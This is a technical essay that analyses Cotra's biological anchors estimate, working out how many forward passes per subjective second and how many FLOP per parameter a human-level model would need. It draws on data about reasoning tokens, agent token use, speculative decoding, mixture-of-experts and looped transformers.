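A text model has no eyes or ears, so it is unclear how much text should count as one second of a person's data. If we count what the typist produces, the model has to process two words per subjective second. Counting everything that reaches the retina, about 10^9 bits, raises that to some 200 million words, which would take a person almost two years to read continuously at 3.5 words per second.

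Cotra's example avoids the difficulty by comparing reading with reading. This is sensible, but the 10^15 FLOP/s estimate covers the whole brain, including the parts that handle sight, hearing and movement, while the data covers only words. A text-only model would therefore be assigned a whole brain's compute for doing only part of what a brain does. This would matter less for Cotra's "virtual human", which might have to watch a screen, follow a meeting and speak.

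Silent thought is harder to account for. Someone working out a proof in a dark, quiet room receives almost no new data, but their brain keeps working. If only input counts, hardly any subjective time passes for the model that matches them, however long they think. *The restless brain* notes that in two of the main areas that receive visual signals, less than 10% of the synapses are devoted to incoming visual information, so much of what these areas process must come from elsewhere in the brain.

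We could instead measure silent thought by its results. Zheng and Meister use the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and another tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish among about a million things. If the guesser usually wins, the first player chose from about that many possibilities in a few seconds, which again gives 10 bits per second or less. But this measures only the final choice and not the work that went into it. For example, a proof that took an hour to find might be only a few lines long.

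This problem arises in practice with language models, because many now write reasoning tokens before they answer. Each token becomes input for the next pass, so the model is processing data even though no new data arrives from outside. Whether this is comparable to a person's silent thinking depends on how much thinking one token replaces, which cannot be determined by counting words or bits.

The definition handles parallel reading better, provided we are careful about what counts as a pass. Davies and colleagues divide running a language model into prefill, when the model processes the text it receives, and decoding, when it generates new tokens one at a time. During prefill, the model already has all the text and can process many tokens together, so in principle it could read a whole book in a single pass.

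A person reading 3.5 words per second needs about eight hours to read a book of 100,000 words. By Cotra's definition, a model that reads the book in one pass therefore goes through about 29,000 subjective seconds. If we count this as a single pass, n is tiny, but q (the FLOP per parameter in that pass) is very large, because the model uses each parameter on every token in the book. Their product, r, is about the same as if the model had read one token at a time. Counting one pass per token is simpler and keeps q close to its usual value. Cotra counts this way when she imagines a mainly language-based model.

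Parallel reading also avoids most of the memory limit, since the chip can use each parameter on many tokens after loading it once. A model of moderate size that only reads can therefore realistically reach 3,000 to 4,000 words per second, as in Cotra's example. A model that has to write, or to act and wait for the consequences, would find that speed much harder to reach.

### Input, output or work done

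"As much data as a person processes" can mean the data a person takes in, the data they produce, or everything they get done in that second. The choice makes little difference for simple reading or copying, but it can make a large difference for a task that involves thought.

Suppose someone reads a 35-word question in 10 seconds, thinks for 300 seconds and types a 20-word answer in 20 seconds. A model gives an equally good answer after 3,300 passes, most of them spent on reasoning tokens.

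| What counts as data | Subjective seconds | Passes per subjective second (n) |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the question | 10 | 330 |
| Output: the answer | 20 | 165 |
| Work: the whole task | 330 | 10 |

The model and its computation are the same in every row. F changes with n because the same total FLOP is spread over a different number of subjective seconds. F therefore depends on how we read the definition, though not on the speed of the hardware. The choice also affects the model size. If we hold F at 10^16 and keep q fixed, using 330 for n instead of 10 makes the parameter count 33 times smaller.

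The best interpretation of a subjective second depends on the purpose. Cotra also measures training data in subjective seconds, and counting input makes sense there because a collection of text contains a definite number of words. Counting work is more appropriate for comparing a model with the brain, because the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s supports thinking as well as reading and typing. A fair comparison should therefore be based on what the model can accomplish with the same computation. However, work is also the hardest of these to measure. Two people may take very different times to answer the same question, and a model may need few passes for one task and thousands for another that a person finds equally easy.

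Cotra does not choose between these interpretations. Her evidence for n includes how fast people read, which measures input, and how fast they speak and type, which measures output.

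## How many forward passes make one subjective second

The model's budget of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second covers all the passes it makes in that time, so making more passes leaves fewer FLOP for each. Cotra gave three arguments for expecting 0.1 to 10 passes per second to be enough for a model running at human speed.

| What people or brains do | What Cotra assumes about the model | Passes per second |
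|---|---|---|
| Each synapse handles a spike about 0.1 to 2 times per second | Parameters do their work as often as synapses do | 0.1 to 2 |
| People speak about 2.5 words per second, read about 4 and type slightly more than 1 | Each pass reads or writes one token | A few |
| People react in 100 to 250 milliseconds | Each pass produces one action | 4 to 10 |

The bottom of the range comes only from the synapses and the top only from the reaction times.

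### Comparing parameters with synapses

A synapse is used each time a spike arrives, and an ordinary network uses every parameter on each pass. For parameters to be used as often as synapses, the network should therefore make between 0.1 and 2 passes per second.

The weak point is that a brain does not use all its synapses at once. In 250 milliseconds, long enough for a person to react to something, the average synapse handles between 0.025 and 0.5 spikes, so at least half of the synapses, and perhaps nearly all, do nothing. An ordinary network making one pass in that time uses all its parameters.

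Some networks are closer to the brain in this respect. A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Cotra mentions one, GShard, as an exception to the usual ratio of computation to parameters. For a network like this, the comparison with synapses gives a different answer:

passes per second = uses per parameter per second ÷ share of parameters used in each pass

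If each pass uses 5% of the parameters, 0.1 to 2 uses per parameter per second means 2 to 40 passes per second. For the same biological estimate, n is 20 times higher than it would be if each pass used every parameter.

There is also a link between this argument and the brain estimate itself. Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses by their firing rate and by the FLOP needed per event. If we then divide by a number of passes equal to the firing rate, the firing rate cancels out:

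FLOP per pass = 10 × synapses × FLOP per event

The factor of 10 is Cotra's allowance for less efficient designs. Conveniently, an error in the firing rate would no longer matter, though estimates of it vary at least tenfold. The FLOP per event still matters, and Carlsmith put it anywhere from 1 to 100. With 10^15 synapses, a pass takes 10^16 FLOP at one FLOP per event and 10^18 at 100.

### Converting words to tokens

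For her second argument, Cotra imagines a model that works mainly with language and handles one token per forward pass. Her figures are in words, so they need converting to tokens. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 essay from Epoch AI, assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute and equates an eight-hour day of thinking with about 240,000 tokens. Eight hours at that speed is 182,400 words, so the essay's figures imply about 1.3 tokens per word.

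| Activity | Words per second | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1 | 1.3 |
| Speaking | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Reading | 4 | 5.3 |
| Thinking, at Epoch AI's rate | 6.3 | 8.3 |

The conversion makes little difference, and even the rate for thinking stays below ten tokens per second. *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives a similar figure of around seven tokens per second to keep up with human thought. Both figures are based on treating thinking as a kind of silent speech. That may be reasonable for planning an email, but it is harder to apply to working out whether a sofa will fit through a door.

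A bigger problem is that speaking and typing speeds leave out the thinking behind the words. This mattered less for the language models of 2020, which usually began their answers straight away, so the number of tokens they wrote was a fair guide to the number of forward passes.

### Reaction times

An ordinary person takes about 250 milliseconds to react, while fighter pilots and competitive video game players can get close to 100. If each forward pass produces one action, a model needs four passes per second to match the ordinary person and ten to match the pilots and players.

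But a reaction time is a delay, and people can act more often than their reaction times suggest. A typist at 120 words per minute presses about ten keys per second without unusually fast reactions, because the typist can prepare the next keystroke while making the current one. Cotra also limits the argument to models that need human reaction times to be transformative. A model that drives a car would need them, but one that does bookkeeping or research could be very useful even if it took several seconds to respond.

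The assumption of one action per pass fits current AI agents badly. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or code editor. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions, or about one action for every 28 a person took.

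An agent can manage with so few actions because each one may do a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a main reason why agents are typically several times faster than people. (METR is a research organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete.) Agents can often write a program in one go where a person would keep revising it, and they need to look up fewer things. But a program consists of many tokens. If an action is a 200-token command that replaces 28 human actions, and each token takes one forward pass, the agent makes about seven passes per human action, not counting reasoning.

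### Several tokens from one pass

In 2020, Cotra could reasonably equate one forward pass with one new token. Many language models can now produce more than one token per pass, using a method called speculative decoding.

*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) explains that the method relies on a model's ability to process tokens together once it has them. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. A pass that checks two drafted tokens therefore yields one to three tokens.

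The checking rule ensures that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. *Beneath the Tokens* (Sah, 2026) describes the rule, which always accepts a drafted token if the large model assigns it at least as high a probability as the small model does. Otherwise, the rule accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability for it divided by the small model's.

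For example, say the next word must be "cat" or "dog". The small model gives each a probability of 50%, while the large model gives "cat" 40% and "dog" 60%. The small model drafts "cat" half the time, and the large model accepts it in 80% of those cases, so "cat" appears 40% of the time. The large model always accepts "dog" and writes "dog" whenever it rejects "cat", so "dog" appears 60% of the time. Both rates match the large model's own probabilities.

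How many tokens a pass yields depends on how often the large model agrees with the draft. If it accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft has k tokens, the average is:

tokens per pass = 1 + α + α² + ... + α^k

With an acceptance rate of 80%, a two-token draft gives an average of 2.44 tokens per pass and a ten-token draft about 4.6. Longer drafts can't raise the average above five, because every token after a rejected one is discarded.

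With multi-token prediction, the large model can do the drafting itself. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes a version that adds a chain of small "draft heads" to the model. Each head uses the previous head's internal state to predict one token further ahead, and the main model then checks the predictions in one pass. According to *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), developers now include such modules in frontier models and can convert existing models to draft several tokens without changing their architecture.

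Sah measured the effect on a small Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, using a separate drafting model that proposed two tokens at a time. Over 360 requests, half with drafting and half without, the median number of tokens per checking pass ranged from 2.37 to 2.60. By the formula above, this corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 77% to 86%. Drafting made the model write 1.91 to 2.19 times as fast. The report has not been peer reviewed and covers one model on one chip, so other systems may gain more or less.

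Drafting speeds up generation but increases the computation per token. To check two drafted tokens and work out a possible third, the large model processes three positions, which takes about three times the arithmetic of an ordinary pass. If this produces 2.37 to 2.60 tokens, the large model does roughly 15% to 27% more arithmetic per token than without drafting, and the small model's work adds to that. Sah attributes the speedup to running the model fewer times, not to faster calculation within each run.

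As with parallel reading, the simplest approach is to count one pass per token, so speculative decoding gives no reason to expect the same budget to allow a larger model.

### Reasoning tokens

The other change since 2020 does increase the amount of computation. Many language models now write reasoning tokens before they answer, and each token takes a forward pass. The model can use these passes to try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Keep the Future Human names OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as models that make many passes per query.

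A model's reasoning can be far longer than its answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) allowed models up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, that is about 32 minutes of thinking. If a model used the full allowance before writing a 20-word answer, it would make about 600 forward passes for each token of the answer. An agent may repeat this cycle many times in one task.

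Human speaking or typing speed is a poor guide to how many forward passes such models need to do the same job.

### Measuring passes per second of human work

We can get a more direct estimate by comparing the tokens a model uses on a task with the time a skilled person takes:

n = tokens the model generates ÷ seconds a skilled person needs

A subjective second can be measured by the work done in it, whereas Cotra's definition refers to data processed. The best starting point for measuring by work is Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR's software tasks that take a person an hour. That is about 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work. Epoch AI prices these tokens at the output rate, so it evidently regards them as tokens the model generates.

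A hypothetical longer task gives a similar answer. If a model generates 5 million tokens on a task that takes a skilled person 320 minutes, or 19,200 seconds, it makes about 260 forward passes per second of human work. The 5 million is an assumption, but a reasonable one. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The 32 million is a limit, and a model may finish a task with far fewer tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly warns that the total money spent running an agent is not a direct estimate of what its performance cost.

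The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, has published figures for longer tasks. Its *More compute, more capability* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, which is about 420 tokens per second of human work. This figure is not comparable with the GPT-5 estimate, because the budget covers the text a model reads as well as the text it writes.

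For agents, reading makes up most of the total. An agent typically sends the history of its task back to the model at every step, so the same text counts as input again and again. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), which tested whether a file of instructions makes coding agents more efficient, gives averages for runs without the file:

| Type of token | Average per task | Share of total |
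|---|---|---|
| Input that the model had already processed and stored | 329,000 | 91.7% |
| New input | 24,000 | 6.7% |
| Output | 5,700 | 1.6% |

The model can reuse stored results for old input instead of repeating those passes. New input takes about as much arithmetic per token as output. In this example, counting all tokens would overstate the number of passes about twelvefold, and counting only output would miss four-fifths of them.

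If the same proportions held for The Last Ones, which is only a guess, about 480,000 of the 30 million tokens would be output. That is seven tokens per second of human work, the same rate that Keep the Future Human gives for human thought. Including the new input would raise the rate to about 35.

| Case | Human time | Tokens | Tokens per second of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low estimate | 1 hour | 100,000 | 28 |
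| GPT-5, high estimate | 1 hour | 1 million | 280 |
| Hypothetical long task | 320 minutes | 5 million | 260 |
| The Last Ones, all tokens | 20 hours | 30 million | 420 |
| The Last Ones, new input and output (guess) | 20 hours | 2.5 million | 35 |
| The Last Ones, output only (guess) | 20 hours | 480,000 | 7 |

Most of these figures are above Cotra's upper limit of ten, and some are more than ten times that limit. The spread is too wide to treat any one of them as the value for current models.

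### Why the figure varies so much

One reason is the length of the task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) compared the number of tokens models generated on 50 of the website's mathematical programming puzzles with the times of the five fastest human solvers. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the number of tokens per correct answer grew with human time raised to the power of 0.64. A problem that took people ten times as long therefore took the model about 4.4 times as many tokens, so n fell by more than half.

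Twenty of the 25 systems analysed showed the same pattern, possibly because models waste tokens on easy problems by checking their work too often, which would raise n for short tasks. The result covers only problems that a model solved in at least half of its attempts.

AISI found exponents of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 for cybersecurity and software tasks, which would mean that n stays the same or falls as tasks get longer. But it also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. If we take these as one thousand, one million and one billion, with a 40-hour week, n rises from about 17 for the minute to 280 for the hour and 6,900 for the week. These figures are hard to reconcile with the exponents, which probably deserve more weight because they come from a fit to nearly 300 tasks, while the token counts are only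 round numbers.

Failed attempts also add to n. Holmes and Schmitt include them in the cost of each correct answer, and found that the median failure used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median success. If a model succeeds half the time, using 100,000 tokens when it succeeds and 250,000 when it fails, each correct answer takes 350,000 tokens on average. Counting only the successes would make n 3.5 times too low.

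*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that an agent's most expensive runs generally use twice as many tokens as its cheapest runs on the same problem, but are no more likely to succeed. Raising a model's token limit, however, lets it finish tasks it would otherwise have to abandon. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The value of n therefore depends partly on how hard a task the operator wants the model to solve.

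The human times are uncertain too. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It thinks these times are probably too long, since the professionals know less about the task than someone who does that work every day. If an experienced employee would take half as long, n doubles. In earlier work, AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The Last Ones also has 32 steps, and using 14 hours for it instead of 20 would raise the figure for all tokens from 420 to about 600.

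### The effect on the size of a pass

If F stays at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the computation available for each pass falls in proportion to n.

| Passes per subjective second | Where the value comes from | FLOP per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Slowest firing rate for synapses | 10^17 |
| 1 | Roughly the speed of typing | 10^16 |
| 10 | Fastest human reactions | 10^15 |
| 28 | Low estimate for GPT-5 | 3.6 × 10^14 |
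| 100 | Within the range for GPT-5 | 10^14 |
| 260 | Hypothetical long task | 3.8 × 10^13 |

Cotra's range allows passes to differ in size by a factor of 100. Using the hypothetical long task instead of her upper limit makes each pass another 26 times smaller.

### Whether hidden working should count

We count every pass, including those that produce reasoning nobody reads, mainly because F has to cover everything the model does in a subjective second. A model that makes 260 passes at 10^15 FLOP each uses 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 26 times its budget. If we left most of those passes out of n, we would greatly overestimate how much compute each pass could use.

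Measuring how fast a person speaks leaves out their silent thoughts, so the comparison may treat people and models unequally. Even when human thinking is counted at Epoch AI's rate of 8.3 tokens per second, GPT-5 uses between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person doing the same software task. There are exceptions, such as translation, which Epoch AI notes GPT-5 can do with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

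A better objection is that today's figures come from much smaller models than the one Cotra has in mind. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 performs between 10^11 and 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At ten passes per subjective second, Cotra's model would perform 10^15 FLOP per pass, more than 1,600 times as many. A network that large might do in one pass what GPT-5 needs many tokens to do. In that case, reasoning tokens partly make up for a model's small size, and the values of n measured today would be too high for a transformative model.

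The evidence on how model size affects token use is mixed. AISI finds that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones, but do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually perform better when they have large budgets, which gives operators a reason to keep using tokens on reasoning. Newer models are not always larger, so neither result directly measures the effect of size.

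We should therefore count hidden passes when we divide F, because the model performs that computation whether or not anyone sees the result. It is much less clear how many hidden passes a transformative model would need. If it did most of its thinking within each pass, n could stay inside Cotra's range. If it worked like GPT-5 on software tasks, n would be between about 30 and 300, and each pass could use only about 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP.

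## What one forward pass costs per parameter

We get the number of parameters by dividing the FLOP available for each pass by q, the FLOP per parameter per pass. In a dense network, which uses all its parameters in every pass, q is about 2. Cotra allowed q to range from 1 to 100 because network designs differ in how often they use each parameter.

### Two operations for each weight

Most of a network's parameters are weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. As in the small layer described earlier, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per pass, for a total of two FLOP.

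Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the formula behind this rule. It applies to the transformer, the design that most language models use:

FLOP per token = 2N + 2 × layers × context × width

N is the number of parameters, excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers. The context is the text the model uses, measured in tokens, and the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network.

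In a standard transformer, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so N is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion. Most of the rest of its 175 billion parameters are in the conversion table. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no arithmetic, but the network uses the table again at the end of the pass to score every possible next token, which takes two FLOP per entry. So q is still about 2 if we count all of GPT-3's parameters. The table makes up a larger share of small models, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that leaving out the scoring step makes estimates of their computation substantially wrong.

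*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, uses the same rule to calculate the computation needed for training. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Together, the two passes take six FLOP per parameter for each training token. Only the two FLOP from the forward pass count towards q. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, training takes about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

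The same paper gives a lower figure for T5, a language model from Google. One half of T5 reads the input and the other half writes the output, so each token goes through only half of the parameters. Averaged over all the parameters, q is 1, the bottom of Cotra's range.

### What attention adds

The second term in the formula is the computation needed for attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, each layer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to get a relevance score for each, then adds up their values, weighted by those scores.

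N already includes the weights used to calculate the three lists. But comparing queries with keys and adding up values use only numbers the network has just calculated, so these steps add FLOP but no parameters. They take more computation as the text gets longer.

For GPT-3 with its full context of 2,048 tokens, the attention term is:

2 × 96 × 2,048 × 12,288 = 4.8 × 10^9 FLOP

The weights take 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so attention adds about 1.4%. If GPT-3 could handle a context of a million tokens, attention would take 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, or 6.7 times as much as the weights, and q would rise to about 15.

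Researchers' formulas for the computation used by attention differ by a factor of two. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares several and shows that Kaplan and colleagues counted the comparison of queries with keys but not the adding up of values, which takes the same amount of computation. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for computer code, counts both steps but gets the same total as Kaplan and colleagues, because each token can attend only to earlier ones, which on average make up half the text. The formula is therefore right as an average over a text, but attention for the last token takes twice as much computation.

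| Context in tokens | Attention compared with weights, on average | Average q | q for the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.4% | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| 100,000 | 67% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 670% | 15 | 29 |

All three rows use GPT-3's layer count and width. The last column matters most for agents, which write each new token at the end of a long history.

Newer models avoid most of this computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two methods that its models use together. The first compresses the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, then selects only the most relevant entries for each new token. The second compresses them much more heavily but uses all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, needs only 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it uses more parameters per token. The weights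 therefore accounted for at most about a quarter of V3.2's computation at that length.

DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) by having some layers reuse the compressed entries and selections of earlier layers. Increasing the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the FLOP needed to write a token by only a quarter. With GPT-3's design, the FLOP per token would rise more than sevenfold.

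Both of DeepSeek's comparisons adjust for numerical precision. The V4.1-Flash comparison, for example, counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit operation and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. The raw number of FLOP may therefore have grown by more than 25%. Even so, a long context probably now raises q much less than the formula for GPT-3 suggests.

### Using each weight at many positions

The high end of Cotra's range comes from designs that use each weight more than once per pass. Her example is convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in an image.

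Suppose a network applies a 3 × 3 filter, which has nine weights, at 100 × 100 positions in an image. Each position takes nine multiplications and about nine additions, so the whole image takes about 180,000 FLOP, or 20,000 per weight.

A complete network has a much lower ratio if it also contains layers that use each weight only once. For example, if the filter's 10,000 results go into a final layer with ten outputs, that layer has 100,000 weights and performs 200,000 FLOP. The two layers together perform 380,000 FLOP with 100,009 weights, or about 3.8 FLOP per weight.

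The ratio also depends on the size of the image. Doubling its height and width quadruples the filter's work but adds no weights.

Cotra sets aside models with ratios above 100 because most of them only process images. She considers them less representative of a transformative model than language models or models trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

This seems reasonable, especially since the high ratios depend partly on how we count passes. A convolutional network applies each filter at thousands of positions in one pass, much as a language model can process a whole book in one pass. If we counted each position as a separate pass, as we do with tokens, the filter would perform only two FLOP per weight per pass.

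The same method of counting computation works for language models that accept images. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, has a separate component that converts an image into a grid of features and combines each three-by-three block into one token. The main network then processes these tokens together with the text. A model watching a screen would therefore process more tokens per subjective second, which raises n, but each token would take about as much computation as a text token.

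### Leaving most weights idle

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their groups of weights (called experts), have a much lower q if we count all their parameters. Ignoring attention:

q = 2 × active parameters ÷ total parameters

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so q is about 0.06. This is well below Cotra's minimum of 1, because her range doesn't cover designs like this. If we count only the active parameters, q is about 2 again.

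A single model can have two values of q. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and uses 8 billion of them per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, so its q is about 0.03 for reading and 0.06 for writing.

In a dense transformer, adding parameters always adds FLOP, so it is hard to tell which of the two improves the model. Mixture-of-experts models let researchers vary them separately. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models with different total sizes and shares of idle experts at each of several fixed training compute budgets.

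At every budget, the best model with a larger share of idle experts predicted text better than the best model with a smaller share. It also had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. The researchers suggest that the extra parameters let the model fit more of the data, while fewer active parameters reduce the compute per token, so the model can train on more text within the same budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in its own training runs at five budgets.

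This has limits. When Abnar and colleagues also fixed the total number of parameters, small models did worse if too many of their experts were idle. Among models that predicted text equally well, those with more idle experts did worse on reading comprehension but about as well on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge. The researchers suspect that reading comprehension suffers because these models do less computation per token, but they say this needs further analysis.

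In the same paper, writing out reasoning before answering helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. A model that does little work per pass may therefore need more passes, in which case a low q would tend to go with a high n.

### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth transformer, sends each token through some of its layers more than once. This adds FLOP without adding parameters, so it raises q.

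*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that can repeat its layers as many times as the operator chooses. Its scores on reasoning tests improved with more loops, up to about the computation a 50-billion-parameter model would need. At that point q is 2 × 50 ÷ 3.5, or about 29. Reasoning tokens also add computation, but they do so through extra passes, which raises n instead of q.

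Other experiments show benefits from looping. *Parcae* (2026) reports a looped model that matches ordinary models up to twice its size, although the gains level off as loops are added after training. But a looped model does more computation than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, which could explain its advantage.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) removed that advantage by keeping the computation per token almost constant. Every model in the comparison sent each token through the equivalent of 20 layers. The ordinary model had 20 separate layers. The looped models had two separate layers at each end and a middle block repeated two, four or eight times. Models that repeated the block more often had fewer layers in it.

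| Times the block runs | Parameters compared with the ordinary model | q | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 | none |
| 2 | 61% | 3.3 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 41% | 5.1 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 31% | 6.9 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The q column follows from the parameter counts and the small amount of computation needed to connect the loops. The last column compares the best model of each type at the same training budget, using the standard measure of error in next-token prediction. In these experiments, a higher q always meant a worse model.

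The researchers also estimated how much repeating a block helps. Running a block four times is about as good as giving it 1.9 times as many parameters, rather than the 4 times it would be if repeating the block were as good as having four different blocks. Running it eight times is about as good as giving it 2.6 times as many. For example, a model with 410 million parameters that runs its block four times performs about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

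These were small models. The largest of the main experiment's 116 training runs used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training computation. The gap for four loops was similar in another comparison with about 20 times as much computation. Better designs may narrow the gap. Adding parallel channels to carry information between loops made each repetition worth more, though still less than a separate block.

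The looped models may have done worse because they had fewer parameters, not because looping itself is harmful. *SMELT* (2026) tests this with mixture-of-experts models by matching the looped and ordinary versions on total parameters, computation per token, and the memory needed for keys and values.

In one comparison, the ordinary model has 12 layers. The looped version runs the middle six twice, so each token passes through 18 layers. It is narrower to offset the extra computation, with a width of 1,056 instead of 1,280. It also has 288 experts per layer instead of 192, to replace the parameters lost by narrowing it.

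Across models with up to 54 billion parameters, looping reduced the training computation needed to reach the same prediction error by 6.8% to 18.0%. But this design doesn't raise q, because FLOP and total parameters both stay almost the same. In the example with 12 layers, q is roughly 0.1 for both versions.

Cotra expected researchers to try to increase computation per parameter, because she assumed that a model with fewer parameters would need less training data. In experiments so far, however, language models have done better with less computation per parameter. Cutting parameters while keeping computation per token fixed made looped models worse, and adding idle parameters made mixture-of-experts models better for the same training budget.

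Her reasoning could still apply where data is scarce. Idle experts are useful partly because the computation they save on each token can be used to train on more text, which helps only if more text is available. If a transformative model had to learn from tasks that take months or years, each example would be expensive, and researchers would have more reason to look for designs that learn from fewer examples.

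### Much computation with few learned parameters

Cotra acknowledges that a program could in theory do an enormous amount of computation with very few parameters. Her example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers wrote a function for judging chess positions but left many of the function's values open, such as how much a safe king matters compared with control of the centre. The system set these values by analysing thousands of games between masters.

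To see how high the ratio could go, suppose a chess program has 1,000 learned values and examines 100 million positions before each move. If judging a position takes one multiplication and one addition per value, the program performs 200 million FLOP per learned value for each move. These are not Deep Blue's actual figures. Finding the legal moves and comparing the results takes further computation but uses no learned values.

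Deep Blue shows that a high ratio of FLOP to parameters is possible, but people wrote its search procedure for a game with fixed rules. Nobody knows how to write such a procedure for the full range of work that a person can do remotely. The genome hypothesis would need a general-purpose system that uses millions of FLOP per parameter per subjective second.

### Two different meanings of 1.5

Cotra's 2020 report uses 1.5 FLOP per parameter per forward pass, according to a spreadsheet from later work on AI takeoff, the transition from fairly capable AI to AI that can do everything people can. Later researchers have built on her forecast to study takeoff, as in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

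Her calculation of the parameter count doesn't use that value. It gives only a range of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. The 1.5 in her calculation is the number of orders of magnitude between the model's FLOP per subjective second and its parameter count.

| Where it appears | What 1.5 measures | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report | Orders of magnitude | 10^1.5, or about 30, FLOP per parameter per subjective second |
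| The spreadsheet | FLOP per parameter per pass | q = 1.5 |

Both could be right only if the model made about 20 passes per subjective second, which is twice the maximum Cotra considered. The spreadsheet also calculates the FLOP/s needed to run a model by multiplying its parameter count by 1.5, which amounts to one pass per second. Someone probably mistook the exponent for a multiplier.

Using 1.5 for q, the FLOP per parameter in one forward pass, causes little error because it is close to a dense network's value of 2. But 1.5 is about 20 times too low if it is read as FLOP per parameter per second. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would then appear to need only 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s to run at human speed, instead of Cotra's 10^16.

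## From operations to parameters, and how sensitive the result is

To convert F into a parameter count, Cotra allows 0.1 to 10 forward passes per subjective second and 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass. Multiplying these gives r, which ranges from 0.1 to 1,000. With F at 10^16, the parameter count P = F / r therefore lies between 10^13 and 10^17.

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range for r is 10, which would give 10^15 parameters. Cotra chose a higher ratio. She took her probability distribution for F and moved all of it down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which amounts to dividing by 10^1.5, or about 31.6:

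10^16 ÷ 31.6 = 3.2 × 10^14

These round to the 30 and 3 × 10^14 in her central estimate. She went above the midpoint because a network with fewer parameters needs less training data. She therefore expected researchers to try to get more computation out of each parameter, which would make higher ratios "somewhat more likely than lower values".

Elsewhere in the same document she is less exact. Her assumptions for the long-horizon hypothesis include a model that performs about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. That is her range for a single pass, so it applies to a subjective second only if the model makes one pass in that time. In an example for the lifetime hypothesis, she pairs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second with 10^15 parameters, so r is 10. For the evolution hypothesis, she imagines 10^18 FLOP per subjective second and about as many parameters, so r is about 1. These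 are only illustrations, but they suggest that she did not consider 30 a precise value.

### Parameter counts under different assumptions

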